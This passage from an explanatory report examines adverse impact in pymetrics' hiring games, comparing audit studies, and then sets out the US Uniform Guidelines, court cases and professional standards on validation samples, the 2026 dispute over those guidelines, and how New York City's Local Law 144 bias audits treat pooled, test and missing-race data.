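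Those 82 positions drew 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied for at least one of them. The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because the 82 averaged about 490 Black applications each, while the other 690 averaged at most about 170. A real gap is harder to detect in positions with fewer applications.

The gaps in the 82 positions were large. The researchers calculated that 11,513 more Black applications would have succeeded if Black applicants had passed at the rate of the most successful group. With 39,986 Black applications to these positions, that is an average gap of 29 percentage points. Even if everyone in the most successful group had passed, the ratio of the Black pass rate to that group's would have been only 0.71.

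Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3% of positions, which drew 14.7% of their applications. Differences between the sexes were small, as in the company's study. Women faced adverse impact in 17 positions and men in one.

The researchers also split each racial group by sex, which the auditors had agreed not to do. They found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Both figures are higher than the 25.9% for all Black applicants, partly because the researchers compare each group with the one that has the highest pass rate. When the groups are smaller and more numerous, chance is more likely to push one group's rate well above the rest.

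The method also explains why the researchers' tables show an average ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants, while the pooled rates give 0.90. The 0.84 is an average over positions, and the comparison in each position is with the most successful group. White applicants average 0.96 on this measure. Dividing 0.84 by 0.96 gives about 0.87, a rough counterpart to the company's 0.93 for Black and White applicants.

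The averages varied considerably between occupations:

| Occupation | Positions with enough data | Average ratio, Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 14.7% |
| Business and finance | 115 | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 0.83 | 7.3% |
| Legal | 11 | 0.82 | 18.2% |
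| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 16.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 25.0% |

The figure for architecture and engineering covers only eight positions, two of which showed adverse impact. The average ratio is a poor guide to the share of positions with adverse impact. Management, for example, has a higher average than office support but twice the share. The table also leaves out more than half of the 772 positions, because 425 had no occupation code and 26 were in smaller occupational groups.

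### Gaps in the 2026 data

The researchers did not know the race of about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect such data at all. In the company's own study, 85% of applicants answered on average. So the ratios may be reasonably accurate for positions where the survey ran, but other employers are missing altogether. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have underestimated total adverse impact. They are probably right about the number of people and positions affected, but the 10.6% could be higher or lower with complete data.

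They also left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. This minimum seems to apply to each group separately, because the number of positions differs from group to group. Thirty is still a small sample. If 58% of White applicants pass, the pass rate among 30 Black applicants must be about 41% or lower (a ratio of 0.70) for the gap to be statistically significant, even with thousands of White applicants and no correction for multiple tests.

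The data come from several countries. Of all applicants, 16% gave the United States as their country, 6.6% India and 3.3% the United Kingdom, and more than half gave none. London was the most common city. The survey used US racial categories everywhere, and the researchers applied a US rule to positions that may have been outside US law. They do not report separate results for US positions. Analysing each position separately reduces the mixing of countries, since the applicants for one position probably live mostly in the same country. The pooled rates mix countries more, and the rate for Asian applicants, for example, combines people in India with Asian Americans.

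The study counted people as passing if they scored above 0.5, as pymetrics does when it reports its own results. Some clients instead sort applicants into three or five bands. If a client interviewed only those in the top band, its pass mark was in effect higher, and its ratio was probably lower than the study's. The researchers did not know what employers did with the recommendations or whom they hired.

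They also had no data on job performance or alternative models, so they could not tell whether an employer could justify a low ratio in court.

The researchers' data agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to review a draft but let it remove only confidential information. The data end in 2022, when another assessment company, Harver, bought pymetrics, and the models may have changed since then. Harver did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked for comment on the study. It has continued to commission audits under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, including two by BABL AI, both titled *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023 and 2025).

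### The case for pooling

The 2023 study addresses a different question, whether a machine-learning test has less adverse impact than the tests employers already use, and an average over many jobs suits that purpose. The company's researchers start from a d of 0.99 for cognitive ability tests. At that d, if half of White applicants pass, 16% of Black applicants do, a ratio of 0.32. For work samples they calculate a ratio of 0.60. The company's marketing paper makes the same comparison, with 32 applicants of colour selected for every 100 White applicants on cognitive tests and 74 for every 100 in résumé reviews.

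This overstates the games' advantage somewhat, because the gap on ability tests is smaller among applicants for the same job, as the evidence on job type showed. With the d of 0.72 for jobs of medium complexity, the ratio would be 0.47, still far below every average for pymetrics, including the 0.84 from the 2026 study. An employer choosing between the games and a general ability test can reasonably expect less adverse impact from the games, but it can't tell from these figures what it would lose in accuracy.

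Pooling also makes estimates more stable. Most of the apparent adverse impact against Hispanic applicants disappeared after correction, and a vendor that reacted to every low ratio would often replace models because of chance results.

However, the average is little help to a Black applicant for one of the 82 positions, or to the employer that has to defend the result. Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators and auditors should measure each position separately, though New York City's official example appears to merge all the data.

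The company's written procedures are in line with its critics' view on this point. Under the fairness guide that Wilson and colleagues quote, staff are to calculate the ratios for one position and location, then repeat the process for every combination of the two. Pymetrics published averages, but if it followed this procedure after release, it had the figures to identify the positions that the 2026 study later found, except any where the group was too small a share of the applicants.

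### What else differs between the studies

| | Northeastern audit | pymetrics' own study | Bommasani and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People counted | Past players | Applicants | Applicants |
| Employers | One project with full data | 26, North American | 156, worldwide |
| Period | Summer 2020 | 18 months in 2019–2020 | December 2018 to December 2022 |
| Unit | One model | 52 models for Black–White ratio | 772 positions for Black applicants |
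| Compared with | Most successful group | White applicants | Most successful group |
| Smallest group counted | Equal shares by design | 2% of applicants | 30 people |
| Result | At least 0.8 up to the 80th percentile | Average of 0.93 | Adverse impact in 10.6% of positions |

The choice of unit, model or position, may matter most. The 1,746 positions in the 2026 study shared 555 models, about three positions per model. A model can have a ratio of 0.9 over everyone it scores and 0.7 in one of its positions, if that position attracts different people. This would count as one acceptable model in the company's study, but as adverse impact in one of three positions in the 2026 study.

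The studies also summarise their results differently. An average of 0.93 and a finding of adverse impact in 10.6% of positions could both be true of the same applicants, and the spread in the company's own figures suggests that something close to this happened. Because the two samples overlap in time, some applications may be in both. Bommasani and colleagues describe the company's study as reporting only aggregate results across all applications. That is slightly unfair, since the study's researchers calculated a ratio for each model, but they did not say how many were below 0.8.

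None of the studies compares a model's ratio in the reference set with its ratio among later applicants. According to its own procedures, pymetrics calculates both for every model, but it has not published them side by side. Doing so would show how well a check on past players predicts what happens to applicants, and for which jobs it fails.

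## What professional standards and US guidelines ask of a validation sample

pymetrics checks its models on past players, most of whom wanted other jobs. US guidance has plenty on whether such a sample can show that a test predicts performance, but very little on whether it can show how groups' pass rates will compare. For pass rates, the federal agencies expected each employer to count its own applicants. The guidance has also lost official support, since the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and other agencies have begun to withdraw them.

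### The sample rule in the Uniform Guidelines

The main rule is section 14B(4), which covers criterion studies, which compare test scores with a measure of work. Under the wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), which has not changed since, the people studied should, "insofar as feasible", be "representative of the candidates normally available in the relevant ...". The relevant labor market means the people qualified and normally available for the job in the area from which the employer hires. The sample should also include, insofar as feasible, the races, sexes and ethnic groups normally available there.

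The sample should therefore represent the labor market, which can differ from an employer's actual applicants. If a warehouse finds its workers through friends of current staff, a sample of its applicants would match the people who take the test but might not meet section 14B(4).

The rule applies whether the employer tests applicants or current staff. With current staff, the employer must also consider how far the test measures what people learn on the job. If a parcel company tests drivers on its delivery zones, for example, experienced drivers will know the zones from years of work, so their scores are a poor guide to which newcomers will become good drivers.

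A vendor that combines samples from several sites has to make sure that the people did comparable work and, where experience affects performance, had been in the job for a comparable time, or else identify the effect of those differences. If a study mixes new sales staff with ten-year veterans, the veterans may both score higher on a product quiz and sell more. Scores and sales will then correlate even if scores don't predict sales among people with equal experience.

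A sample can also go out of date. Under section 5K, employers should consider changes in the job and the relevant labor market when deciding whether a study is still current, but the agencies set no fixed time limit.

Section 14B(4) does not apply to content evidence, because an employer that uses content evidence has to show that the test represents the work. An employer can therefore support a programming exercise with content evidence without a sample of programmers. Construct evidence usually does require a sample, because it normally depends on at least one criterion study.

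### Pass rates and the applicant pool

The Guidelines base adverse impact checks on the employer's own records. An employer with more than 100 staff should check each job at least once a year, for every group that makes up at least 2% of the local labor force or of its applicable workforce. Under section 4A, an employer that has many applicants and tests them often may keep records on only a sample of them. In the Code of Federal Regulations text, that sample must be "appropriate in terms of the applicant population and adequate in size". This is the closest the Guidelines come to a rule on samples for pass rates, and it concerns a sample of the employer's own applicants, so a vendor's past test-takers or paid volunteers would not meet it.

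Applicants can also be a misleading group, and section 4D covers two ways this happens, one of which is special recruiting. Suppose an employer usually gets 40 Black applicants, and half of them pass, the same rate as for White applicants. One year a recruitment campaign brings in another 60 Black applicants, many without the usual training, and 12 pass. The Black pass rate falls from 50% to 32%, and the impact ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.64. The agencies may decide that this is not adverse impact, because the campaign made the pool atypical of the group's normal applicants. A vendor that included that year in its figures would overstate the test's usual adverse impact at that employer.

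The other problem arises when an employer discourages people from applying. If its conduct puts off all but the most confident women, those who still apply may pass almost as often as men. In that case, Section 4D allows the agencies to find adverse impact even though the impact ratio is above 0.8.

If an employer keeps no records and a group holds fewer of its jobs than the group's share of the relevant labor market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. A vendor's pooled figure does not replace those records.

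### What "feasible" excuses

Under section 14B(4) of the Guidelines, a sample has to match the labor market only as far as is feasible. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, an employer's duty to do a study at all depends on whether one is "technically feasible." Section 16 defines a criterion study as feasible if the employer has enough people to reach statistical significance, a wide enough range of scores, and an unbiased and reliable measure of performance. A study of current staff may fail the condition on the range of scores because of range restriction.

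Many employers would have too few staff to meet the first condition. If scores correlate at 0.3 with performance among current staff, a study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of finding a significant result. At a correlation of 0.2, it needs about 194. The agencies do not expect employers to hire anyone just to make a study possible, but employers may enlarge the sample by grouping jobs that involve substantially the same major tasks.

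Under section 6B, an employer that can't do a validation study should still normally change the test to remove the adverse impact or find another justification for the test that federal law accepts.

The Guidelines also call for studies of fairness in a narrow sense. A test may be unfair if one group typically scores lower without a matching difference in job performance. Such a study needs enough people from each group, doing comparable work with comparable experience. The agencies therefore place the duty mainly on large employers and test developers. A small firm using its own test will generally be exempt. The agencies also warn that severe range restriction in only one group can produce misleading evidence of unfairness, the problem Roth, Le and colleagues simulated in 2014.

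If a fairness study is not feasible, the employer may keep using an otherwise valid test unless its own discrimination made the study infeasible. For example, a company that refused for years to hire Black workers could not use its small number of Black employees as a reason for not studying them.

### Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody

The Supreme Court considered a poorly matched sample in a case about Albemarle Paper three years before the agencies issued the Guidelines. The company ran a mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, where it had once reserved the skilled jobs for White workers. It later required applicants for those jobs to pass two general ability tests, one of them the Wonderlic. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were related to the work. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a study of current employees,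 which plant officials carried out without his supervision.

The study covered 105 employees in ten groups of jobs. Supervisors compared the workers in each group two at a time and chose the better performer. The company then correlated these rankings with the test scores. The correlations were significant for only some jobs. In several groups, one version of the Wonderlic gave a significant result but a supposedly equivalent version did not.

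In 1975 the Court found several defects in the study. The results were inconsistent, and nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied. Most of the job groups studied were near the top of their promotion ladders, while the company gave the tests to people entering at the bottom. The study also covered "job-experienced, white workers", while the job applicants who took the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not White. The Court cited psychologists' professional standards, under which a developer should determine a test's validity on people of the same age, or in the same educational or vocational situation, as those who will take it.

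The study had so many faults that the decision does not show whether the mismatch between employees and applicants would have been enough to reject it. The agencies addressed both defects in 1978. Section 14B(4) covers the people in the sample, and section 5I covers the level of the job. An employer may test for a higher job only if most of the people hired who stay will probably reach it within a reasonable time, which is rarely more than five years.

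Albemarle had relied on a sample of established employees, which is still the easiest kind for vendors to get. A modern vendor would probably have more people and a better measure of performance, but a plaintiff could make the same two criticisms if all the data came from a client's established staff.

Two members of the Court worried about how far the ruling went. Chief Justice Burger objected to "slavish adherence" to the EEOC's guidelines of the time. Justice Blackmun thought that applying them too rigidly would force employers to choose between impractically expensive studies and hiring by quota. The Justice Department made much the same argument in 2026.

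### Choosing the labor market

Courts have also had to decide which labor market is relevant. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a school district outside St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. The district had hired 405 teachers over two school years, and 15 of them (3.7%) were Black. Whether that number was suspicious depended on where one drew the boundary:

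| Area counted | Black share of teachers | Black hires expected | Gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| St. Louis County and the city | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 |
| The county without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 |

Chance could easily explain the gap if the comparison left out the city's teachers, but could hardly explain it if they were included. The district argued for leaving them out because the city's schools were trying to keep their teaching staff half Black and so drew many Black teachers away from the suburbs. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether to include the city. It also rejected comparing the district's teachers with its pupils, since only qualified teachers could have applied.

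*Hazelwood* was about intentional discrimination, but the Court applied the same comparison to disparate impact in *Wards Cove*, the Alaskan cannery case. The Court said the workers should have compared the people holding the jobs in question with the qualified people in the relevant labor market. Where data on the market are hard to get, it accepted figures on otherwise qualified applicants. Congress overrode part of the decision in 1991 by returning the burden of justifying a practice to the employer. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that Congress left in place the requirement to identify a specific practice.

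Both cases concern whom an employer hired, so they give a vendor no direct rule for choosing a reference set. They do show that a national or worldwide set poorly matches what courts examine, usually one employer's jobs and the area from which it can recruit.

### The professional texts

Three US bodies for education, psychology and measurement jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition covers school exams and clinical questionnaires as well as hiring tests. The federal agencies intended their validation rules to be consistent with generally accepted professional standards, and named the 1974 edition as an example.

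Under Standard 1.8, a developer should describe the people in a validity study "in as much detail as is practical and permissible", including their main social characteristics. For employment tests, the accompanying comment mentions whether the people were applicants or current job holders, their experience and education, and the mix of sexes and ethnic groups. A vendor with an unrepresentative sample can comply by disclosing who was in it.

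Standard 5.8 says that norms should refer to "clearly described populations", which should also include the kinds of people with whom an employer will ordinarily want to compare its own test-takers. A percentile has no meaning until the reader knows whose scores it ranks. If a vendor sets the pass mark at the median of its past users, those users are in effect a norm group, so an employer hiring electricians has good reason to ask how many of them were electricians.

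If an employer uses a test for a purpose for which nobody has validated it, Standard 1.4 requires the employer, as the test user, to "justify the new interpretation" and collect new evidence if necessary. Another standard requires a developer that claims its test is suitable for particular subgroups to supply the information to support that claim.

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the US professional body for psychologists who study work, recommends in the 2018 edition of its *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* that the sample in a criterion study be "reasonably representative" of the work and the candidates. A difference between the sample and the candidates deserves attention when credible research shows that it affects validity.

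That condition makes the *Principles* more permissive than section 14B(4). A vendor whose sample is 15 years older than the applicants can reply that no research shows that age matters for its test. This may be a fair answer for a long-established ability test, but there may be no research on a new game or video interview simply because the product is new.

The *Principles* also treat studies of applicants and studies of current employees as giving comparable results for cognitive tests, but warn against assuming this for other kinds of test. Personality questionnaires are an obvious example, because applicants may exaggerate their answers.

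In 2023 SIOP published recommendations on AI-based assessments. It expects these assessments to meet the same standards as other tests: scores should be fair, job-related, consistent and accurate in predicting performance, and the developer should document its decisions. When a model learns from data, the applicants may differ both from the people whose data trained it and from the people on whom the vendor tested it.

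| Text | What it covers | Whom the sample should resemble | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform Guidelines, 14B(4) | Criterion studies | Candidates normally available in the labor market | "Insofar as feasible" |
| Uniform Guidelines, 4A | Pass-rate records | The employer's applicants | Only for employers with many applicants |
| *Standards*, 1.8 | Validity studies | Nobody in particular; the developer describes the sample | As far as practical and permissible |
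| *Standards*, 5.8 | Norm groups | People with whom users will compare their test-takers | Only if the test has norms |
| SIOP *Principles* | Criterion studies | The work and the candidates | "Reasonably"; differences matter if research shows an effect |

The *Standards* and the *Principles* both treat unequal pass rates as a reason to look harder for bias in a test, not as proof of it, so they concentrate on whether scores mean the same thing for each group. Neither has a rule for building a sample to measure an impact ratio. A vendor can therefore follow both and still advertise an impact ratio from a sample unlike any employer's applicants.

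### Borrowing evidence from other employers

Few employers can run a good study of their own, so the agencies let them use someone else's. Suppose a vendor has studied call-centre staff at a bank, and an insurer in San Antonio wants to buy the same test. Under section 7B, the insurer can rely on the bank's study if it meets three conditions:

1. The study meets the Guidelines' technical standards and clearly shows that the test is valid.
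2. Analyses of both jobs show that the two groups of staff do substantially the same major tasks.
3. The study examines fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that is a significant factor in the insurer's own labor market.

The third condition would be a problem if the bank had hardly any Hispanic staff. But if the insurer cannot feasibly study fairness itself, it may use the test until studies elsewhere show that the test is unfair or a study of its own becomes feasible. Section 7D rules out borrowing if some other difference between the two settings is likely to affect validity significantly.

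These rules require a closer match between the jobs than between the people. The insurer does not have to show that the bank's staff had similar schooling or came from a similar place, unless such differences are likely to affect validity. It also remains responsible for complying with the Guidelines. Section 9A rules out relying on a test's reputation, promotional literature or testimonials. Employers can also conduct a cooperative study, and each can rely on it unless something about its own situation is likely to affect validity significantly.

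From 1977 onwards, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter made a more ambitious case, known as validity generalization. Studies of the same test in similar jobs had often disagreed, so many people had concluded that validity depended on the workplace. Schmidt and Hunter argued that most of the disagreement came from small samples and other statistical flaws. If the true correlation were 0.3 everywhere, about 28% of studies with 70 people would still find no significant result, and the employers that ran them would wrongly conclude that the test did not work for them. On this view, an average over hundreds of studies is better evidence than a small local study.

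The argument is convincing about small studies. Both professional texts accept evidence from meta-analysis, though under the *Standards* the test and the measure of performance should be comparable with those in the earlier studies. Courts have been more cautious. In *EEOC v. Atlas Paper Box* (1989), an employer relied on general research on ability tests to defend its use of the Wonderlic for clerical jobs. The federal appeals court rejected this defense because the company's expert had never visited the office or studied the jobs, and the court wanted evidence that those jobs resembled the ones in the research.

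Validity generalization has a further limit for vendors because it concerns correlations between test scores and job performance. A test that predicted performance equally well in two kinds of job could still have a different impact ratio in each, as the research on job type showed. It can also be unclear whether two tests are similar enough to count as the same test. Decades of studies of human interviewers are weak evidence for software that scores recorded interviews, since the software may base its scores on quite different things.

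### The 2026 dispute over the Guidelines

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026, in answer to a question from the EEOC's chair. The office's basic objection is that employers will take race into account out of fear of liability for unequal pass rates under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. The office says the Constitution forbids the government to push employers into this. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven acted unlawfully when it threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better on it.

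The office therefore reads disparate-impact law narrowly. It presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and similar requirements are job related. Under this reading, an employer need only show that its practice is a reasonable way to achieve a valid business aim, and could be liable only if the practice has no plausible connection to the job. The office also requires strong proof from the person suing, on the cause of the disparity and on the alternative practice.

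The office considers the Guidelines' rules for validation studies far too demanding. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study, 25 for construct evidence and 19 for content evidence, and says that the typical employer finds them incomprehensible. It also complains that employers have to pay for costly studies and then for litigation over whether the studies are good enough. The agencies require validation only where there is adverse impact, but the office says that almost every practice has some impact on some group, and that an employer won't know whether a practice has adverse impact until it checks.

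That reply overstates the burden, because under the four-fifths rule a small difference in pass rates generally does not count as evidence of adverse impact. The complaint about complexity is stronger. A firm with 40 people in a job cannot do the kind of study section 14 describes, and it would need a specialist to find out what the rules expect instead.

A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal to the opinion on 1 July. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (Husch Blackwell, 2026) summarises it, though the guidance in the title concerns affirmative action and is separate from the Uniform Guidelines. The former officials argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because its text covers practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They point out that the opinion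 relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that it offers no evidence that the law pressures employers to hire by race. They also reject its use of *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision on drawing congressional districts by race. They worry that employers will adopt AI screening tools without checking them against the requirements of the job.

The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, adds in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that only Congress and the courts can change the law.

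The former officials seem to have the stronger argument about sample quality. Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991, requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is "job related for the position in question". The Justice Department bases its looser test partly on housing and voting rights decisions. *Albemarle* was a Title VII case about a validation study, and the department's opinion cites it only on alternative practices. The Supreme Court could adopt the department's reading, but until it does, lower courts have to follow *Albemarle*.

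If courts adopted it, an employer could defend a test without a validation study, so the rules on samples would matter little to its defence. Applicant data would matter more to the people suing, who would have to prove that the test had caused the disparity. A vendor's pooled figure would be of little use to either side.

### Where the Guidelines stand

The agencies that adopted the Guidelines together in 1978 are now abandoning them one at a time.

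| Agency | Step | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department | Opinion that the Guidelines are unlawful | Issued 9 June 2026 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Removal of references from federal hiring rules | Interim rule in effect from 31 July 2026 |
| Labor Department | Rescission of its own copy | In effect from 26 October 2026 |
| EEOC | Plan to rescind the interpretive parts | Sent to the White House for review; apparently not final by early December 2026 |

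The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal government, succeeded the Civil Service Commission, one of the original four agencies. When OPM announced the change, it said federal hiring practices must still be job related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. NT Lakis, an employment law firm, says the change has limited practical effect on private employers.

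The Labor Department applied the Guidelines to federal contractors under a 1965 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department's contract compliance office (OFCCP) explains in *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) that removing its copy of the Guidelines does not affect how other agencies use them.

The EEOC's decision matters most for private employers. The National Law Review reported in July that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The law firm Seyfarth noted that the plans were then only agenda entries. Law360 reported that the commission has since sent its proposal to the White House. Unless a final rule takes effect, the EEOC's copy of the guidelines, including section 14B(4), remains in its regulations.

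Government policy has not been entirely consistent. In June, the same month as the Justice Department's opinion, the White House office that reviews regulations extended its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026).

A 2025 executive order had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports. But the opinion does not bind courts or protect employers from private lawsuits or state agencies. Some states and cities have their own rules on hiring tests, including audit requirements.

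Rescinding the Guidelines would leave Title VII and the Supreme Court's decisions as they are, but it would remove the official text that lawyers on both sides cite when they argue about a study. The professional texts would probably replace much of it, since the Court used an earlier edition of the *Standards* to criticise Albemarle's sample. Employers might also lose something, because the *Standards* and the *Principles* have no four-fifths rule and no equivalent of section 7B's step-by-step conditions for borrowing a study. An employer that relied on a vendor's evidence would have to persuade a judge, with expert witnesses, that the vendor's sample was similar enough to its own applicants.

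## What data bias-audit laws accept

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate the tools' impact ratios every year and to post a summary on their websites. The law sets no minimum ratio. The city lets the auditor use results from another employer's applicants or from invented ones, and the ratios leave out anyone whose race or sex is unknown. The European Union's AI Act requires vendors to use data that suit a tool's purpose and setting, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a ratio.

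### Historical data, test data and other employers' data

The New York law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things.

The rules on data are in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). "Historical data" are the records that employers collect while using the tool on real candidates, and "test data" are any other data. Auditors should normally use historical data, from one employer or several. The department gives three examples of what an employer or employment agency may rely on:

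| Experience with the tool | Its own data alone | Data from several employers | Test data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never used it | It has none | Yes | Yes |
| Six months, too little data | No | Yes, if it adds its own | Yes |
| Three years, enough data | Yes | Yes, if it adds its own | No |

The department does not require the other employers to have hired for similar jobs or in similar places, and it sets no minimum for the employer's own share of the records. The audit must be less than a year old, but its data can be older. Suited, which sells an assessment to law firms, describes an applicant pool that goes back to December 2020 in its *Model Audit Results*.

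An employer may use test data when it has too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. The phrase is puzzling because significance describes a difference between groups, not a data set. If two groups pass at the same rate, the difference will not be significant however many applicants there are. The department gives no minimum number of records, so auditors have to decide how many are enough.

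In practice, the quality of test data varies widely. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) covers every audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source for the other 9%. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. If every group's scores come from the same random process, the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the tool does to real applicants. Other firms use invented résumés, a method the vendor FairNow offers, according to the OECD's *FairNow* entry. The result then depends on how the designers make the groups' résumés differ.

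For tools that give scores, the auditor counts everyone above the sample's median as passing, regardless of the employer's pass mark. If two groups of equal size have a d of 0.2, the audit will show an impact ratio of about 0.85. But if only the top tenth of the higher-scoring group meets the employer's pass mark, the actual ratio is about 0.69.

### Publishing other employers' results

Suppose a hospital has screened applicants with a vendor's tool for three years. The vendor's auditor adds the hospital's records to those of the vendor's other clients.

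| | Group A applicants | Passed | Group B applicants | Passed | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 35 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Other clients | 20,000 | 12,000 (60%) | 10,000 | 5,700 (57%) | 0.95 |
| Published pool | 20,400 | 12,200 (59.8%) | 10,100 | 5,735 (56.8%) | 0.95 |

The hospital's own gap is statistically significant, since chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 samples. But its applicants make up only 1.6% of the pool, so they barely change the published ratio. Under the department's third example, the hospital may post the pooled ratio of 0.95. It must describe the source of the data, but it does not have to disclose its share of the pool or its own ratio. It could also have had only its own records audited, and an employer with a better ratio than the pool's would have good reason to do so.

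Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its posted audit included. They found identical figures in audits of HireVue's assessments posted by different employers, and concluded that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably published results from the same analyses.

A change in a pooled ratio from one year to the next is also hard to interpret. The bank Standard Chartered has posted an audit of the pymetrics games with pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*. Among the 2024 applicants it covers, 59.0% of Black applicants and 57.1% of White applicants passed. In the data for 2018 to 2022 that Bommasani and colleagues studied, the rates were 52.5% and 58.3%. The vendor may have improved its models, or different employers may have been using them. It may also be that more Black applicants now apply for positions with high pass rates, and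 that the gaps within positions are as large as before.

The auditor, BABL AI, requires a vendor to justify why its data are representative. It marked this criterion "PASS" for pymetrics, but the only detail it published about the data set is its date range, January to December 2024. BABL AI also states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free", but pymetrics describes its tools as "fair and unbiased" in the accompanying summary.

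The research institute Data & Society described the law as being about how tools behave toward "the actual population of job seekers" in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, written while the department was drafting its rules. An audit of pooled data covers actual job seekers, but most of them may never have applied to the employer that publishes the audit.

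### Small groups and unknown race

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and pass rate and explain the omission.

The department's invented example shows why this can be reasonable. Of 2,571 applicants, 17 are Native American or Alaska Native women, and seven of them pass. Their ratio is 0.79, the only one below 0.8 in the example. If one more had passed, it would have been 0.90. These women are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could leave their ratio out.

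But because the 2% threshold is a share, it can require a ratio for a tiny group and make one optional for a large group. In the department's other example, which has only 168 applicants, a group of four is above the threshold, so the auditor has to calculate a ratio for it. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), an audit of a résumé-matching model from the vendor Eightfold, includes about 129,000 applications from Native American or Alaska Native people. That is enough for a precise ratio but only 0.8% of the applications with known race, so BABL AI included the ratio although it did not have to.

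People whose race or sex is unknown are a much larger gap. The summary must report how many there are, but the auditor leaves them out of the ratios. In the 2024 pymetrics data, race was unknown for 317,513 applicants and known for only about 157,000.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far applicants of unknown race could move each ratio. Suppose 110 of a group's 200 applicants pass (55%) and the most successful group passes at 60%, giving a ratio of 0.92. Now suppose another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all 100 belonged to the first group and failed, its pass rate would fall to 110/300, or 37%, and the ratio to 0.61. If all 100 belonged to it and passed, the ratio would rise to 1.17. Allowing for such extremes, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that applicants of unknown race had the same racial mix as the others,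 the share fell to 28%.

These are worst cases, since a ratio reaches its lower bound only if every unknown member of the group failed. An auditor could narrow the range considerably by publishing the pass rate of the unknown applicants, which it can calculate from its existing records. The researchers recommend this, but the city does not require it.

### How many employers comply

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for bias audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice telling applicants about a hiring tool (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

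These counts are hard to interpret because an employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors left out another 20%, mostly for Indigenous groups, because of the 2% rule. The results are likely good in part because employers choose what to publish. In a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

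A year later, Gerchick and colleagues found less favourable results, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This conflicts with the earlier count less than it seems to, because a full audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two) and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%. Some of the low ratios probably came from small groups and chance.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the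 calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

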